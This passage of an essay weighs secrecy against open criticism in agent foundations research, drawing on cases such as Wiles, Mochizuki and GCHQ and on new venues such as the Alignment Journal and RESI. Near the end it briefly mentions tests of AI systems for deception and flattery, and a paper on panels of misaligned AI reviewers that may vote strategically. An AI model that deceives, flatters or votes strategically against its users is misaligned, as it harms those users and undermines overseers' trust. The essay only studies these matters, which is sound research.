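Agent foundations seems to fit the narrow conditions well: few people work on it, useful results are rare, and nobody can easily tell which approach is best. But in Zollman's model, every researcher who tests the new treatment gets fresh evidence from nature in each round. People trying to work out what an agent is get no such evidence, and MIRI's private programme relied instead on a sense of becoming less confused.

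The difference matters most when a theory is wrong. In the model, a worse treatment keeps producing bad results, so even an isolated enthusiast eventually drops it. But a theorist might feel they are making progress 60% of the time whether the theory is right or wrong, and trust that feeling as much as D trusts her trials. By the same calculation as before, a theorist who starts out as confident as D would then have a 56% chance of never giving up a false theory. So in a field without experiments, isolation protects unpopular ideas equally well whether they are good or bad.

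Something else then has to expose mistakes, and the philosopher Helen Longino has argued that criticism does this even in experimental sciences. Evidence supports a theory only against background assumptions, which people who share them rarely notice. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she set out four conditions that a community has to meet for its criticism to be effective:

- *Venues.* There are recognised places for criticism, and people take it as seriously as original research.
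- *Uptake.* The community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism, so it does more than tolerate critics.
- *Public standards.* Critics and defenders can appeal to some shared standards when they judge a theory.
- *Tempered equality.* People's arguments count because of their quality, not because of their power or position. The equality is tempered because a community may still give more weight to people who have shown greater ability.

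Zollman's simulated researchers exchange results but never criticise one another, so none of them can point out that a trial used the wrong method. In the ulcer case, by contrast, an earlier study had warned that Palmer's type of stain was unsuitable for finding the bacteria, and Palmer even cited it. Wide publication can spread a mistake, but it also increases the chance that a reader will notice it.

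A private group could meet all four of Longino's conditions among its own members, but this would be difficult. Its standards are public only to insiders, and if leaders decide who may see a project, they also decide who can criticise it. Longino's conditions are ideals, though, and she didn't measure how much worse a community does without them. Four episodes, three of them from mathematics, give some idea of how much the conditions matter.

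### Andrew Wiles's private years

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. Andrew Wiles, a mathematician at Princeton, then spent seven years on that conjecture and told almost nobody.

Wiles kept his own work secret but continued to learn from other people's. At a conference in 1991, his former supervisor John Coates told him about a new method that Matthias Flach had developed from earlier work by Victor Kolyvagin. Wiles spent much of the next two years adapting it. In early 1993 he told one colleague, Nicholas Katz, about his work and presented the argument to him in a graduate course, where Katz found no errors.

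Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge that June and submitted it to a journal, which appointed six referees, including Katz. This time Katz had to go through his part of the manuscript line by line, and he sent Wiles a question whenever he couldn't follow a step. In August one of these questions exposed a serious gap. The new method didn't establish a bound the proof needed. Wiles tried to repair it alone for several months, then asked his former student Richard Taylor to help. In September 1994 Wiles realised that an approach he had dropped years earlier could fill the gap, and the proof appeared in 1995.

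Wiles is the best example for MIRI's claim, and isolation may well have helped him concentrate. But he knew exactly what he had to prove, and other number theorists could recognise a proof of it. Katz missed the problem in the proof as a trusted listener and found it as a referee, which suggests that the duty to check each line mattered more than the choice of reader. A private group can ask a colleague to check each line, but someone who helped develop the argument may find it harder to doubt.

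### The Italian school

From about 1890, Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques, later joined by Francesco Severi, made Italy a world leader in algebraic geometry, the study of curves, surfaces and other shapes defined by polynomial equations. They published openly and often, but they relied on a trained geometric intuition that members of their school shared and outsiders found hard to check.

Enriques published a proof of a central theorem about surfaces in 1905. Severi, who had relied on similar reasoning, pointed out a fatal gap in 1921. By then Henri Poincaré had proved the theorem by different methods, so the theorem was not in doubt, but Enriques and Severi argued for years about how to prove it geometrically. Geometers managed this only around 1960, with new tools that Alexander Grothendieck had developed. Insiders found the error, but they took 16 years and couldn't repair it.

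Severi's later work had worse problems. In the 1930s he claimed that a finite number of parameters could describe certain classes of points on a surface. In 1968 the American mathematician David Mumford proved that this is false for a large family of surfaces. Mumford used a technique Severi had helped develop, and remarked that in this case the Italians' technique had been better than their intuition.

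Oscar Zariski, who did most to expose the wider problem, knew the school from the inside. He had studied in Rome in the 1920s, where Castelnuovo told him that the school's methods had reached a dead end. After moving to the United States, he wrote a survey of the Italian results and, while doing so, found many of the proofs incomplete. He then spent years rebuilding the subject with modern algebra, as did André Weil and Bartel van der Waerden.

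The Italian algebraic geometers' intuition often led them to real discoveries. In the 1960s, for example, Kunihiko Kodaira confirmed and extended Enriques's classification of surfaces. But the geometers could not rely on intuition to identify which of their claims were false. MIRI's researchers run a similar risk when they rely on "research taste", whether or not they publish.

### The abc conjecture

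Shinichi Mochizuki's work is an example of developing a new mathematical language almost alone. The abc conjecture concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c* of positive whole numbers with no common factor. In 5 + 27 = 32, for example, the prime numbers that divide the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is smaller than 32. It is unusual for *c* to be larger than this product. According to the conjecture, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many sums have a *c* larger than the product raised to that exponent.

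In August 2012, Mochizuki, a professor at Kyoto University, posted four papers totaling more than 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture. They used a theory he had developed over many years, with so much new terminology that few other number theorists could follow it, even after workshops in Oxford and Kyoto.

In March 2018, more than five years after Mochizuki posted the papers, two outsiders, the German number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with him and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that the argument for one statement, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that small changes could not fix. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating separate copies of the same object as if they were identical. In 2021 a journal run by Mochizuki's own institute published the papers. He was its chief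 editor but took no part in the decision.

Most number theorists have not accepted the proof. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit wrote that support was now limited to a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. The American mathematician Kirti Joshi took a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), arguing that the many versions of arithmetic the theory needs do exist, but that the theorem Mochizuki relies on gives no way to produce them. Joshi has proposed a broader theory that would include Mochizuki's as a special case.

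Mochizuki has since turned to Lean, a computer program that checks formal proofs. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, October 2025) responds to what he saw as mathematical misunderstandings and discusses Lean as a way forward. By April 2026, he and several colleagues had skeletal Lean code for the disputed step. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), which he called a preliminary progress report, presents Lean as a way to communicate the theory as well as verify it.

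MIRI thought isolation would spare researchers the effort of translating new ideas into familiar terms. Mochizuki's case suggests it may only postpone that effort. Katz found the gap in Wiles's proof in about two months, largely because Wiles wrote in a language other number theorists already used. Logical induction was easier for outsiders to understand because it used familiar ideas about betting and computation. A theory a group develops in private for ten years could be much harder for outsiders to understand, as Mochizuki's was.

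### A secret that GCHQ didn't use

Secret research can produce correct results too. Until the 1970s, cryptographers generally assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that this might not be necessary. If the receiver took part in the encryption, anyone could use a public key to lock a message that only the receiver could unlock. But Ellis wasn't a number theorist, and he couldn't find a mathematical function that would do this.

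Nobody at GCHQ found a workable method for almost four years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. His method was essentially what is now called RSA. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies two secret primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33, and recovers the 4 as the remainder. To work out the exponent 7, an eavesdropper would have to know the two primes, which are very hard to find when the product has hundreds of digits.

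Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, tried to find a flaw in Cocks's idea. He failed, but found a second method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel. So colleagues checked the work well, but they didn't know what to do with it. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and GCHQ put neither method to practical use.

Researchers outside GCHQ soon found the same things. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976, along with a method of key agreement like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman read their paper and had found RSA by the following spring. They got from the idea to a working function in less than six months, while GCHQ took almost four years. This is only one comparison, and by 1976 computers had improved and mathematical interest had grown. But because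 Diffie and Hellman had published, they didn't have to wait for their employer to hire a number theorist. Their published work later made public-key cryptography part of everyday internet security. GCHQ revealed its part only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

The episode is evidence against both sides of the argument about secrecy. A closed organisation can find and verify a major result if it employs enough able people and can recognise a solution. But secrecy kept the idea from the rest of the world only briefly. If alignment theory contains ideas that could speed up AI, other researchers may also find them within a few years, and a group that kept them private would have given up outside feedback for only a short delay.

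### Scientists cut off by war

Individual cases can't show how isolation affects an ordinary researcher. The First World War offers better evidence, because it separated scientists for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Journals arrived late or not at all, organisers cancelled conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted those from Germany and its partners.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, combined lists of the world's university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After World War I began in 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to the other camp's pre-war work didn't fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of its new work, not just refusing to cite it.

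They then compared researchers who had depended on the best foreign work with researchers who hadn't. American biochemists, for example, had relied on leading research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied more on American work. After 1914, the number of papers the biochemists published in these journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the best foreign work also produced less research that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

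War disrupts research in many other ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues controlled for changes that affected a whole camp or field, and when they excluded chemists, who were the most involved in weapons work. After losing access to foreign research, scientists who had relied on the top 1% of it saw their output fall at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times as much among the more productive half of scientists as among the other half.

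The two camps' research also diverged, judging by the titles of their papers. This kind of diversity helps in Zollman's model, but here it came with less output and fewer outstanding results. Iaria and colleagues could not tell whether some of the divergent ideas proved useful much later.

The 30% figure doesn't apply directly to a group like MIRI, which could still read everything that others published. In this respect its researchers were more like Wiles than the biochemists. But they lost early news of unpublished work, which people often share only with colleagues who share something in return. Other agent foundations researchers were more like the biochemists, because MIRI's policy cut them off from the newest work of the field's leading group.

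### When a leading scientist dies

Outsiders can also stay away from a field whose work is entirely public. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject, without using citation or collaboration data, to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

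After a scientist's death, former collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more. In a 2015 version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%. Many of the additional papers came from researchers new to the subfield. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

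The leading scientists did not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Fewer than 1% of these scientists sat on the panels that review grant applications to the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders arrived where the leading figure's remaining collaborators were especially close-knit or had influence over funding and publication.

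The effect is modest, and Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying it to other kinds of science, giving pure mathematics, with its very small teams, as an example of a field with a different structure. Agent foundations is much more like pure mathematics than biomedicine. The finding still suggests that a dominant group can discourage useful newcomers without meaning to. MIRI led agent foundations for years and hired people who shared its taste, so it could have had this effect even if it had continued to publish everything.

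### What applies to a few dozen theorists

The cases of Wiles and GCHQ suggest that a small group can safely prove theorems in private, as long as someone who had no part in a proof eventually checks every line. A group can now also check proofs with Lean, without showing them to anyone. But Lean only checks whether a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. It can't check whether a definition of an agent captures anything important about real AI systems, which is what MIRI and its reviewers disagreed about most.

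New concepts are riskier to develop in isolation. The Italian geometers could not see the limits of their shared intuition, and Mochizuki's readers had to learn an entire theory before they could object to one step. In both cases, outsiders would have had an easier job if they had started earlier. An outsider can learn a ten-page theory of agents in an afternoon and, by following it as it grows, still understand it when it reaches 500 pages.

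Zollman's results also support a different arrangement from the one MIRI chose. Sparse communication helps when it keeps people from talking one another out of a good idea, but isolating a group whose members already agree doesn't do this. If a field has 30 researchers, three groups of ten could each pursue their own approach and exchange results twice a year. A bad argument could mislead at most ten people before the other twenty examined it, and a good one would reach everyone within six months. A field this small could also publish everything and get much the same benefit by paying two or three people to keep working on approaches that most others have dropped.

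The models and the war study are much less useful for predicting the size of these effects. The researchers in Zollman's models learn from trials, and the scientists the war separated worked mostly in large experimental fields, where counting papers is a reasonable measure of output. Nobody has a comparable measure for deconfusion, so a private group could lose 30% of its progress without noticing.

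Without such a measure, it is also harder for the group to know when to stop working in private. Wiles had planned to end his isolation once he had a complete proof, and GCHQ could at least recognise a working cipher. A group trying to become less confused may never reach such a point, so it would need to set a date in advance for showing outsiders whatever it has.

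## Can so small a field recruit and review in the open?

After MIRI turned to policy, other organisations took over recruiting people into agent foundations and getting the field's papers read. MIRI had expected secrecy to hurt recruiting. The newer organisations mostly work in public, so outsiders can get some idea of how many people an open field of this size attracts and how many of them can review its work.

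### New people or agreed problems

In *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott took the value of the research for granted and discussed how to strengthen the field. One reader was disappointed that they discussed mentorship and grants but not the technical problems. The reader thought a field gets a shared approach only after people with many viewpoints work out which problems matter and try many methods, until one method solves many of those problems. Hoping for newcomers with completely new agendas seemed to the reader like unwarranted helplessness.

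The reader wanted researchers to name the most important problems as specifically as they could. The reader suggested, for example, explaining what it means for an agent to have goals of limited scope, as people often do, and finding out how capable and how correctable agents with incomplete preferences could be, which is close to Thornley's subject. Researchers would then say which problems most needed someone trained in a field such as neuroscience, and whether methods such as infra-Bayesianism had solved enough to justify their complexity. The reader guessed that probably none had. One of the three participants agreed and was open to holding such a discussion.

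Another contributor to *What's next for the field of agent foundations* argued almost the opposite, that it would be a mistake to demand clear feedback or a planned route to an application from everyone, because many great scientists laid the groundwork for their theories without them. The contributor also warned that people who concentrate on narrow, concrete problems before they know what they are talking about may produce conceptual work that is predictably irrelevant.

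Both are reasonable, but a list of problems is more useful to outsiders than to insiders. Clifford Cocks could solve James Ellis's problem as a newcomer to GCHQ because Ellis knew what would count as a solution. Agent foundations researchers often don't know what would count as a solution to their problems. If the people who write the list then recruit only those who find its problems important, they will repeat the weakness of MIRI's hiring. Publishing the list with reasons would at least let other people criticize it.

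A third suggestion was to study agents for their own sake. On this view, alignment is part of the field's history and motivation, but its technical questions are about agents themselves, such as how stable their goals are. Climate scientists often want to reduce the harm from climate change, but it would be odd for their journals to reject a paper because it had no clear use for that. Studying agents in this way would widen the pool of recruits and referees, since a biologist or an economist can judge a theory of goals without having a view on AI risk. But climate scientists can check their theories against temperature records, and a theory of agents would need a comparable test, perhaps on animals, companies or AI systems.

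### The Iliad conferences

Iliad, which does and supports mathematical research on alignment, has organised the largest meetings. *Announcing ILIAD* invited people to a free conference where participants could propose and lead their own sessions. About 120 came to Berkeley for a week in late August and early September 2024. The speakers confirmed in advance included Garrabrant, Kosoy, the physicist James Crutchfield and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had worked on algebraic geometry. *Announcing ILIAD* listed one track on how agents reason, cooperate, believe and desire, and another on causal models of their incentives.

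A second conference, ODYSSEY, drew more than 100 people in August 2025. Iliad then planned a smaller meeting solely on the mathematics of agency, for about 35 people over five days at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The top of the range from Arb Research's 2025 survey was 31 people, so a meeting of that size could hold the whole field on a narrow definition.

Attendance is a poor measure of recruitment, because many attendees already work on alignment. A better measure is how many are still working on agent foundations a few years later, and that number doesn't have to be large. If a field of 30 people loses 10% of them each year, it needs three lasting recruits a year to stay the same size, and a conference of 120 could supply them if one participant in 40 stayed.

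Iliad also runs a course, the Iliad Intensive. The materials for its April 2026 cohort, which about 20 people helped write, include exercises and a group of modules on agency. Iliad released them in May, so a student anywhere can try the work before applying for anything. This is part of what Donald Hobson feared would be lost when MIRI went private.

People who want to stay also need somewhere to work. One new group, AIXI Labs, is named after the theory of an ideal agent that Dewey discussed in 2017. Its founders want to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI would endanger humanity, and to build prototypes of safeguards based on theory. A working prototype would answer Dewey's objection that nobody had used AIXI in this way. Principia, a neighbouring project in London on the theory of how neural networks learn, advertised for two or three research fellows on six-month contracts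 that might be extended. Short contracts let a group try people out, but they give academics little reason to leave secure jobs.

### Nine papers in eight months

Iliad's organisers also tried to get papers reviewed. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes a divide between academics and alignment researchers that they hoped to bridge. Some academics considered alignment work sloppy and thought it often reinvented existing ideas, while some alignment researchers thought academics were slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers saw substantial truth in both complaints.

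Their first issue contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. It took more than eight months, which they called silly, and they thought it should take two at most. They had assigned each author two other papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Applying a consistent standard was also harder than they expected. But the papers were generally good, and there were enough of them, which had been the main uncertainty.

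The organisers reported about 25 submissions to the proceedings. At 2.5 reviews each, that makes about 62 reviews, or two for each person in a field of 31. People could find the time, but they would be reviewing one another. They would share many assumptions, and some would be friends or competitors. For outside scrutiny, the field needs referees who don't work in it, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy found only one academic to review *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*.

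For some subjects, the organisers were willing to accept an imperfect review if the alternative was no review. In those cases, the reviewer could tell readers how uncertain the assessment was.

ODYSSEY offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing a summary for readers. Reviews cost about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond in the discussion after the conference. The payments, the conference deadline, or both may have helped with the first reports.

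### The Alignment Journal

The proceedings led to a permanent journal, which the physicist Jess Riedel and the researcher Dan MacKinlay manage. It is meant for theoretical work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but has little chance at a machine-learning conference, often because it doesn't improve any benchmark score. Soares complained about this gap in 2018.

*An Alignment Journal*, which sets out the planned policies, treats expert reviewers' attention as the scarcest resource. The journal's editors expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scale starts with a base fee of $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for excellent work, then adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the summary. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review submitted a week early would earn $600, and an excellent review submitted two weeks early, with the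 summary, would earn $1,500.

The editors thought it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper on review. A typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so review would add between 1.5% and 6% to that cost. They acknowledged that payment also creates problems. An editor who decides what counts as excellent may favour friends, and reviewers may suspect that they will be paid more for praise than for criticism. Many government researchers and some foreign students can't accept the money, although the journal would let them direct it to a charity. The editors may abandon payment if the effects turn out badly.

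Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper, and the discussion is confidential. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes their names by default. These rules reward careful reviewers and protect junior ones who criticise a senior author. But the editors admitted that a reviewer whose criticism gets a good paper rejected may never have to defend that criticism in public.

The journal also plans to announce papers under review and let any researcher volunteer to review them. This suits a field where useful outsiders are hard to identify, because volunteers may bring unexpected methods and include people the editors wouldn't have thought to invite. Editors will also use language models to search for more candidates, which is safe because editors can ignore bad suggestions.

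#### What a reviewer can tell readers

In the Alignment Journal, a reviewer will write an abstract that explains a paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. Readers of an ordinary journal learn only that the referees approved the paper. The authors can ask for changes to the abstract, or withdraw the paper if they can't accept the wording. ODYSSEY's organisers worried that this would cause conflict, but it caused very little.

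One ODYSSEY abstract concerns a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory (UDT), which is related to FDT, the theory he had defended against MacAskill. Demski proposed a formal definition of a fair decision problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted they lacked. He then proved that in certain fair problems, a UDT agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. A second theorem gives conditions under which this trust is justified.

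Daniel Herrmann, who wrote the abstract, told readers that the theorems needed strong assumptions and that the proofs might seem anticlimactic. He thought the main contribution was conceptual. He also pointed out a hidden choice in the framework, which treats two copies of an agent, one seeing red and one seeing green, the same way as a single agent that might see either colour.

An example shows why someone might object. Suppose whoever sees red can pay $1 to give $10 to whoever sees green. If a coin toss decides which colour a single person sees, a policy of paying gains that person 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 on average. If there are two people, one always pays and the other always collects. A selfish person might accept the policy in the first case and reject it in the second. Herrmann noted that Demski's treatment fits updateless theories more naturally than it fits their rivals, so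 it is of limited use for deciding between them.

This is useful criticism, and it reached every reader of the paper. But Herrmann was also the announced leader of the agents track at the first Iliad conference, so he was not a distant outsider.

#### What the journal will review

*The Alignment Journal* (2026) lists agent foundations among the subjects its editors especially welcome. A paper's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark, and can be a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong." The editors also want more negative results, including failed attempts at formalisation if the author can explain why they failed. MIRI's private programme might have produced such a paper if MIRI had been willing to describe what stopped the programme.

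Readers of the first announcement raised several objections. One thought that most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical, and wanted the journal to accept speculative work that was unclear even to its author. A member of the journal's team answered that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal, and that it needed a good editor for each subject to review it well. They added that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered. The later scope includes moral philosophy but still requires precise arguments. Half-formed ideas of the kind MIRI compared to Faraday's notebooks would probably not qualify, even though criticizing them early could save the most time.

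Another reader thought the announcement was written more for LessWrong users than for academics, and cited phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". The team promised more conventional wording. Others worried about receiving many bad AI-written papers. In a reply below *An Alignment Journal*, the editors said they expected to reject these by hand at first, and left open how soon they would need automated tools.

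The journal is more independent of MIRI than the field's earlier forums were. One of its eight senior editors, Kosoy, is a former MIRI research associate, but the board also includes professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. The journal is less independent of the wider alignment community, because it shares a parent organisation with Iliad, which provides much of its operational support, and gets its money mainly from funds that support AI safety. How much outside scrutiny a paper gets will therefore depend on which reviewers the editors find.

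MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. At the time, its website listed four papers under review and none published. Three of the nine reviewer places were filled, and two papers had no reviewer. These figures are very early, because the journal had only just opened to everyone. But the editors eventually want to publish within about a month of submission, which they can't do if papers wait weeks for a reviewer.

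### What cryptographers might bring

Some outsiders have started their own institute. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The founders want to turn vague ideas about safety into precise definitions, then invent mechanisms that satisfy those definitions or prove that none can.

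Cryptography shows the value of a good definition. If secure encryption is defined as "nobody can read the message," a bad scheme can meet the definition. A stricter definition, which grew out of work by Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in the 1980s, takes the form of a game. An attacker picks two messages and receives one of them encrypted. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess which message it is noticeably more than half the time.

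The toy version of RSA from GCHQ's story fails this test. Suppose the two messages are the numbers 4 and 5. The attacker encrypts both with the public key and gets 31 for the 4, as before, and 26 for the 5. If the encrypted message is 31, the attacker knows it was a 4. Larger primes don't help, so the definition leads to a new design in which the sender adds randomness to each message.

Logical induction has a similar form, since it requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market. So the founders' experience is relevant, especially to the objection in Open Philanthropy's review that nobody had explained why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones. But cryptographers start with a clear idea of what the attacker wants, and they learn that something was wrong when a code is broken. People disagree much more about what a safe superintelligence should do, and none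 exists to test. RESI answers that researchers can study the principles any such system would have to satisfy, and it plans to try promising designs in current systems.

Cryptography's approach might also make some agent foundations research unnecessary. A cryptographic protocol is supposed to work no matter how its users think or what they want, and something similar may be possible for AI. In one paper under review at the Alignment Journal, a panel of AI reviewers judges another AI's proposals, though none of the reviewers shares the user's goals. Suppose the user values apples and oranges equally. One reviewer cares only about apples and the other only about oranges, and each approves a proposal only if it provides more of that reviewer's favourite fruit. Any proposal that both approve gives the user more of each, even though neither reviewer is aligned with the user.

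The paper generalises this to panels that tolerate some disapprovals. It also warns that if reviewers vote strategically, a more permissive rule can lead to unsafe outcomes even when each reviewer is aligned. A mechanism like this needs no account of how the reviewers think, but the proof still depends on the theory of agents because it assumes that each reviewer has a utility function. Thornley questioned this kind of assumption.

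RESI had not settled its working groups' topics or leaders in September 2026, so its founders' record in cryptography is better evidence than anything the institute has done. RESI promises to share ideas early and openly and to host a steady stream of visitors. Academics of its founders' standing are now choosing to work on the foundations of AI safety, whereas in 2016 Open Philanthropy had to ask such academics to look at this work.

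### What a proof checker can't review

By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and proof checkers such as Lean had certified some of the proofs. These tools could relieve human reviewers of much of their most laborious work. In 2016, a reviewer had to notice that a quantity in the proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* might depend on later observations. Writing the proof in Lean would have required the authors to specify what the quantity depended on before the program accepted it.

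Checking the definitions is harder. Another paper under review at the Alignment Journal extends a theorem that sufficiently general and nearly optimal agents must contain a model of their world. The earlier theorem covered only agents that never act at random and can see everything relevant, and the new paper removes both restrictions. Here, an agent "contains" a model if someone can approximately reconstruct its environment from what it would do.

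In a corridor with food at the left end and water at the right, an agent goes left when told to find food and right when told to find water, so an observer can work out where both are. The observer could also work this out from a table with two entries, "food: left" and "water: right", but many people would hesitate to say that the table has a model of the corridor, or that it is an agent. Checking every step of the theorem's proof in Lean wouldn't help settle this. Someone has to decide whether the definition captures what matters about having a model, and the answer may depend on what the theorem is for. A table may be good enough for extracting knowledge from an AI, but it isn't good enough for predicting how the AI will plan in a new corridor.

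An AI reviewer can comment on definitions too, although nobody can certify its judgement in the same way. The AI conference AAAI gave an AI-written review to all 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting, at a cost of less than $1 each. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the largest gaps was in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

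Newer models may do better. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of economics and policy research, compared model and human ratings of a few dozen papers. The strongest models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as the human ratings agreed with one another. But the sample was small, and agreement with human reviewers is a poor test in a field where they may all make the same mistake. A model that learned about agents from the same few papers could make it too.

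The Alignment Journal's editors plan to show reviewers an AI report only after they have written their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions. RESI's founders want AI agents to help earlier, by looking for cases that break a proposed definition. This may be the more valuable use for agent foundations. A counterexample such as the two-entry table is easy to understand once someone has found it, and people can judge for themselves whether it matters.

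AI makes faster progress on problems where success can be measured. Anthropic tested AI agents as automated researchers on ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery, partly because this kind of task can be scored. It reported that the resulting method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Agent foundations researchers have theorems to prove, but no similar way to measure whether they have chosen the right ones.

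In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science wrote that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video in which an author explains the work. An engineer can use a correct theorem about a fast algorithm even if nobody understands the proof, but the purpose of deconfusion is to help people think clearly, and a theorem about agents hasn't done that yet if its own authors can't explain it. A field that fits in one seminar room can check for understanding more easily than a large conference can, by asking authors to explain their definitions in person and inviting a few people from other fields to question them.
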